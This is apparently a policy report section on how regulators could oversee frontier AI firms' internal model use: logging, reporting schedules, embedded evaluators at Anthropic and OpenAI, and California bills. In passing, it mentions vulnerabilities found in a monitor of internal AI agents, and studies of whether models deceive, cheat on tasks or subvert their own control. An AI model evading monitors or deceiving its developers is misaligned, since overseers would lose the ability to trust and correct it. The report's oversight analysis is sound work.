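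Privacy is a more serious objection. Engineers may ask a model about their health, a dispute with a manager or how to report their employer to the Attorney General. If the employer can read those conversations, full logging could deter the people regulators rely on to reveal what a report leaves out. The firm could reduce this risk by storing names separately from conversations, requiring a second person's approval to match them, and recording everyone who reads the logs. It should also promise not to use the logs to judge employees' performance or trace whistleblowers. Staff would still have to trust the firm to follow these rules, so an engineer would be safer writing a complaint elsewhere.

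Complete logs are also a security risk because they would put unreleased research, passwords that staff had pasted by mistake, and examples of attacks that got past the monitor in one place. Deleting old logs on a fixed schedule limits what a thief can take, which is the best argument against keeping everything for years.

A firm that logs its own staff's use of its models may still exempt outsiders. Google DeepMind does not log external evaluators' pre-release tests of its models, to protect the evaluators' intellectual property, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI offers evaluators a similar arrangement on request, where technically possible. The exception is reasonable, but a regulator should know about it before treating the logs as complete.

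### What firms say about testing before internal use

The July 2026 edition of the index includes a survey of developers that covers internal deployment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that five of the nine companies returned it and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

OpenAI said its external safety tests were complete only after broad internal deployment, when many teams already had the model for normal use. Another company, apparently Meta, said it had finished its external tests beforehand. The published table shows only two answers to each of the three questions on internal deployment, too few to establish what is normal in the industry. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate internal risks before broad internal use.

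The survey also asked what level of safety testing each company requires before broad internal deployment. OpenAI didn't name one. It wrote that internal deployment becomes a risk of its own once models are highly capable of hacking, and that it was speeding up work on tests and safeguards. It also described a monitor that reviews the full history of "all standard internal coding agent deployments", including the models' reasoning. This covers much of what Adler wanted, though the word "standard" leaves room for exceptions. The other company that answered, apparently the Chinese developer Z.ai, reported formal rules less strict than those for release. It said it keeps logs for at least 30 days and analyses all internal use for abnormal activity.

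Developers also described what they would do if tests showed that a model, even a model they never meant to release, exceeded their own limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI has no written policy that requires it to tell any outside body in that case. Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that it hasn't mitigated.

Answers in earlier editions varied just as much. In July 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) about safeguards that apply during development, whether or not it releases a model, but said it had no models at the "Critical" level of capability. In the November edition, companies' answers ranged from having no formal requirements for internal deployment to making the same effort as for release. xAI said that outsiders had tested its model before broad internal deployment, but didn't name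 them.

All these answers come from the companies. OpenAI's admission that its external tests came late is fairly believable, because the company had nothing to gain from it. xAI's more flattering answer is hard to believe without a named tester to check it with.

### When a report falls due

Maheshwari and colleagues decide whether a new report is due by asking three questions:

1. Does the system pose a higher risk than any the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or comes from a new training method that makes its aims harder to judge? If not, this standard requires no report.
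2. Has a change or a serious incident undermined the last safety case, or is there no safety case yet? If so, the developer reports within 14 days.
3. If the safety case still holds, have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer files a routine update, which may largely repeat it.

Charnock and colleagues similarly propose a report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

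The table compares three schedules using the dates of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and announced on 7 April. For the 14-day rule, the period is assumed to start when internal use begins.

| Report due | Mythos Preview | The example firm's unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| On release | 7 April | Never |
| At the end of each calendar quarter | 31 March | Up to three months after use begins |
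| Within 14 days of a major change | 10 March | 14 days after use begins |

Tying reports to model releases is convenient because developers already write system cards then, but Greenblatt argued in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* that other approaches would be considerably better. Companies rush to release models, so staff would hurry through any new document that could delay a release. He thought most of the risk probably came from internal use, and worried that tying safety work to release would suggest that nothing dangerous happens before it. He preferred something like quarterly reports.

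Greenblatt also opposed requiring a report before internal use begins, because that would make the rush worse. With quarterly reports, regulators judge a new model by what they know about the previous one until the next report arrives. This works while each model is only slightly more capable than the one before and safeguards have some margin to spare. If AI research speeds up sharply, a three-month-old report may describe a much weaker system than the one in use, so reports would have to come more often.

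A report triggered by a change arrives soonest, but the firm decides whether the change was big enough to report. Maheshwari and colleagues treat adding a single new tool as minor. The example firm could describe giving its automated copy permission to edit training code as adding one new tool, although that permission greatly increases the model's opportunity to do harm. A quarterly deadline limits the damage from such a misjudgement, because the permission should appear in the next report even if the firm thought it unimportant.

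A few facts can be reported without judgement, so the trigger for reporting them could be stricter. A firm could send a short notice when it begins using a new model internally and another when it first lets any model change training code, and explain the risks later. The permission history would show whether it had sent the second notice on time.

### Why a firm might assess less

SB 53 covers only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a developer that makes fewer has less to report. Suppose each assessment has a 10% chance of finding something embarrassing, independently of the others. Over a year, a firm that makes one assessment has a 10% chance of having to report bad news, while a firm that makes one every month has a 72% chance of having to report it at least once. The firm that makes more assessments is probably safer, but its reports will look worse.

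Charnock and colleagues also recognised that pressure to publish findings could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. Confidential reports reduce this risk but don't remove it, because a regulator who reads bad news may still investigate.

Some of their questions are harder to avoid because they require facts instead of assessments. A firm can't avoid a question about how many people have access by declining to study the matter. If it answers that it doesn't know, the regulator learns something important about its controls.

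For tests, Maheshwari and colleagues would require the firm to give a reason for each kind of evidence it leaves out. Their example is METR, which skipped some sabotage tests of GPT-5 and explained that the model's abilities were too limited. Under this rule, the example firm could not simply report that it had not run a test. A regulator could compare the firm's reasons with what other developers had managed to test.

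## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI: checking what companies report

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let researchers from other organisations work inside their offices and read records that the companies don't publish. The researchers could compare a company's account of its internal models with the evidence behind it, which no state law will require until Illinois's audits begin in 2028. Their access lasts only as long as the company agrees, but a California bill introduced in December would make it compulsory.

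### METR's access to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that frontier developers should give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He cited banking as a precedent, because some supervisors work alongside the staff of the banks they oversee. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage and disputes the comparison.

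Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. Its six members have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 春夏冬 (2026) described their access as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can make them redact certain sensitive findings.

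Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators read the material and publish their conclusions. Another advantage is that the six, unlike Anthropic's own staff, don't get their salaries from the company.

### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR's most detailed findings so far come from a study that began two months before the October announcement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. The answer affects how often regulators need reports on internal models.

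METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

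Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one score. After October 2025 the score rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

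METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own researchers didn't agree on the share. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and the causes simply add together, an 80% share means that the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one.

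Staff who answered informal polls said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Like the share of code that AI writes, this figure could lead a regulator to overestimate how fast the models were improving.

### What Anthropic redacted

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR reported that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

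Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The company's reason is believable, but an official would most want to see the redacted bottlenecks and forecasts, because they bear on whether research will speed up further. Anthropic could show them to a regulator without revealing them to rivals by using a confidential annex like the one Maheshwari and colleagues proposed for insider risks.

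Redaction also did not address evidence that METR never received. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and improving its models' abilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### What readers of the August risk report missed

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic put its central estimate there at just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative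 than "less than two".

This factor of two measures something different from METR's November assessment. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) makes clear that in August, Anthropic was comparing the speed of its research with how fast the work would go without AI. METR compared the recent improvement in Anthropic's models with their improvement in an earlier period.

The difference between "less than two" and "possibly more than two" mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a post that the company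 seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It made the announcement in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, which gives a company a strong reason to be careful. A firm with no plans to sell shares to the public doesn't have to file one.

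Someone who read only the public August report would not have learned how close Anthropic's estimate was to two, or that the company was unsure whether the true figure was above or below two. That reader would probably have had no remedy under SB 53, because "not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

She could not have corrected the picture by testing Anthropic's public models. Mowshowitz pointed out that, with those alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR dated each unreleased model from when most employees could first use it. Developers don't have to include that date in their summaries to California or their registration in New York.

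METR (2026) also reviewed the same section of an earlier Anthropic report, from February. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey whose sample METR thought was too small, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the public version. An official who received a two-paragraph summary would not have seen the survey.

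### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluator to delay publication.

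Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will look for models trying to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. One of its four questions is whether this happens during internal deployment. If the team finds a model deceiving OpenAI in ordinary internal use, OpenAI may have to report a critical safety incident to California, because the exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception would not apply. Apollo Research would have no duty to report it.

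Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and covers the alignment tests OpenAI runs on its models late in training. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it wants to learn how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. The pilot could show whether OpenAI's test results deserve trust, but not what permissions its internal agents have.

A narrow scope can still produce useful findings. METR and Redwood Research had earlier spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents, as it stood on and before 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had patched those affecting the system in use, but that METR had not verified this. A state inspector could have returned to check that the patches had been made.

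The right to ask for a delay is reasonable when a report describes a way past a monitor. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), in September OpenAI had already listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for outside assessments. But during the delay, neither the public nor the state knows about the problem. Software companies often report security flaws to a public agency at once and to the public later, and the same approach could work here.

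In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it didn't meet Altman's pledge, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. Apollo Research also won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is valuable because readers can at least learn which questions the assessors weren't allowed to pursue.

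### Access by consent

Gyges argued that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One member of the team that studied Anthropic's acceleration had discussed a job there and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

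Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its assessment. METR told the public that the company had removed most of the best evidence and should have worded its risk report differently, which a captured evaluator is unlikely to do. The objection about authority has held up better. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator in that position can be honest and still hesitate over which criticisms are worth making.

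Funding creates a similar problem. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic agreed that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. It also acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

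Even if METR were perfectly independent, it would not be doing a regulator's job. It has no general duty to report its findings to Cal OES, which does not have to act on what METR publishes. If Anthropic broke its own safety framework, METR could describe the breach, subject to redaction, but only the Attorney General could sue. Outside evaluation also does not cover developers that invite no evaluators in, such as the example firm.

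The state can sometimes get the missing evidence anyway. A company's contractual right to redact a publication doesn't normally block a subpoena, and the FTC already planned to question METR. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea. However, routine subpoenas could make companies less willing to let evaluators in.

### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

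The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) posts at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. Its rules give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Their access is also like an employee's, but the plant's owner can't withdraw it.

Federal bank examiners have comparable powers. They can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and some work permanently inside the largest banks. What they learn is confidential by law, so a bank can't publish its own examination report.

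| | METR at Anthropic | Resident nuclear inspectors | Bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | The company's consent | Federal law and the plant's licence | Federal law |
| Who employs them | A nonprofit | The regulator | The regulator |
| What the public sees | Conclusions, with redactions | Most inspection reports, without trade secrets and security details | Very little |
| Power to compel changes | None | The NRC can fine a plant or shut it down | Their agency can fine a bank, restrict its business or remove its managers |

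Bank supervisors see nearly everything, but the public learns hardly anything. METR publishes its conclusions and isn't required to tell the government anything. Nuclear inspection comes closest to informing both the government and the public, and it might be the better model for AI if an AI regulator could keep secrets as well as the NRC does.

Neither system has prevented serious failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The resident inspectors had missed it. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that it did so in large part to spare the owner expense.

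Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found examiners too deferential. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Congress had tried to limit one cause of capture by making senior examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they had overseen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years.

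Access also achieves little if nobody acts on what it reveals. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not pushed hard enough for the bank to fix them.

Legal powers would therefore answer Gyges's objection about authority but not the one about closeness. An evaluator who shares an office with a company's engineers for years may come to see its risks as they do, no matter who pays her. Fixed terms and a waiting period before she can work for the company would help. OpenAI's arrangements with its assessors already include cooling-off periods.

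### AB 1: making the access compulsory

California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, and Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, is a formal co-sponsor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would also lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, as a catastrophic risk.

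The best argument for AB 1 is that SB 53 lets officials receive a summary without giving them a clear way to check it. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a small team with inside access can check what a company reports within a few months and find important discrepancies. A statutory duty would also cover developers that would never volunteer, and let evaluators criticise a company without risking their access. Several people at the companies like the idea, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who supports the bill based on what he has heard, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes Google will back it, though neither speaks for his employer.

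Mowshowitz expects opponents to complain that AB 1 would entrench the biggest developers. He replies that its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers and so would put them at a disadvantage. That answers the complaint for small firms that build on other companies' models, but it is less convincing for a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would have to find room and staff time for evaluators while still raising money.

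Finding enough good evaluators may be harder. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a lower threshold would cover more models and perhaps more developers. If the state had to accept whoever was available, it could repeat New York City's experience with weak bias audits. An evaluator who moves between rival developers could also unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another. Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses AB 1, expects legislators to fix technical problems in the text.

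The new threshold would make it easier to establish that the example firm is covered. Its rented cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about three days, compared with 29 days for the present threshold, so an official who learned of the cluster would have much better grounds for asking questions. An evaluator inside the firm could then read the access lists and permission history herself. But no one could send an evaluator until the official learned of the cluster or the model.

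State Senator Josh Becker introduced a more aggressive bill, SB 27, on the same day. It would make developers wait before using new models for AI research, limit the share of computation they devote to that research, and set minimum spending on safety and security. The state couldn't enforce those rules without knowing when internal use began and how a company divided its computation. METR had information on when internal use began at Anthropic, but the company stopped it from checking how computation was divided.
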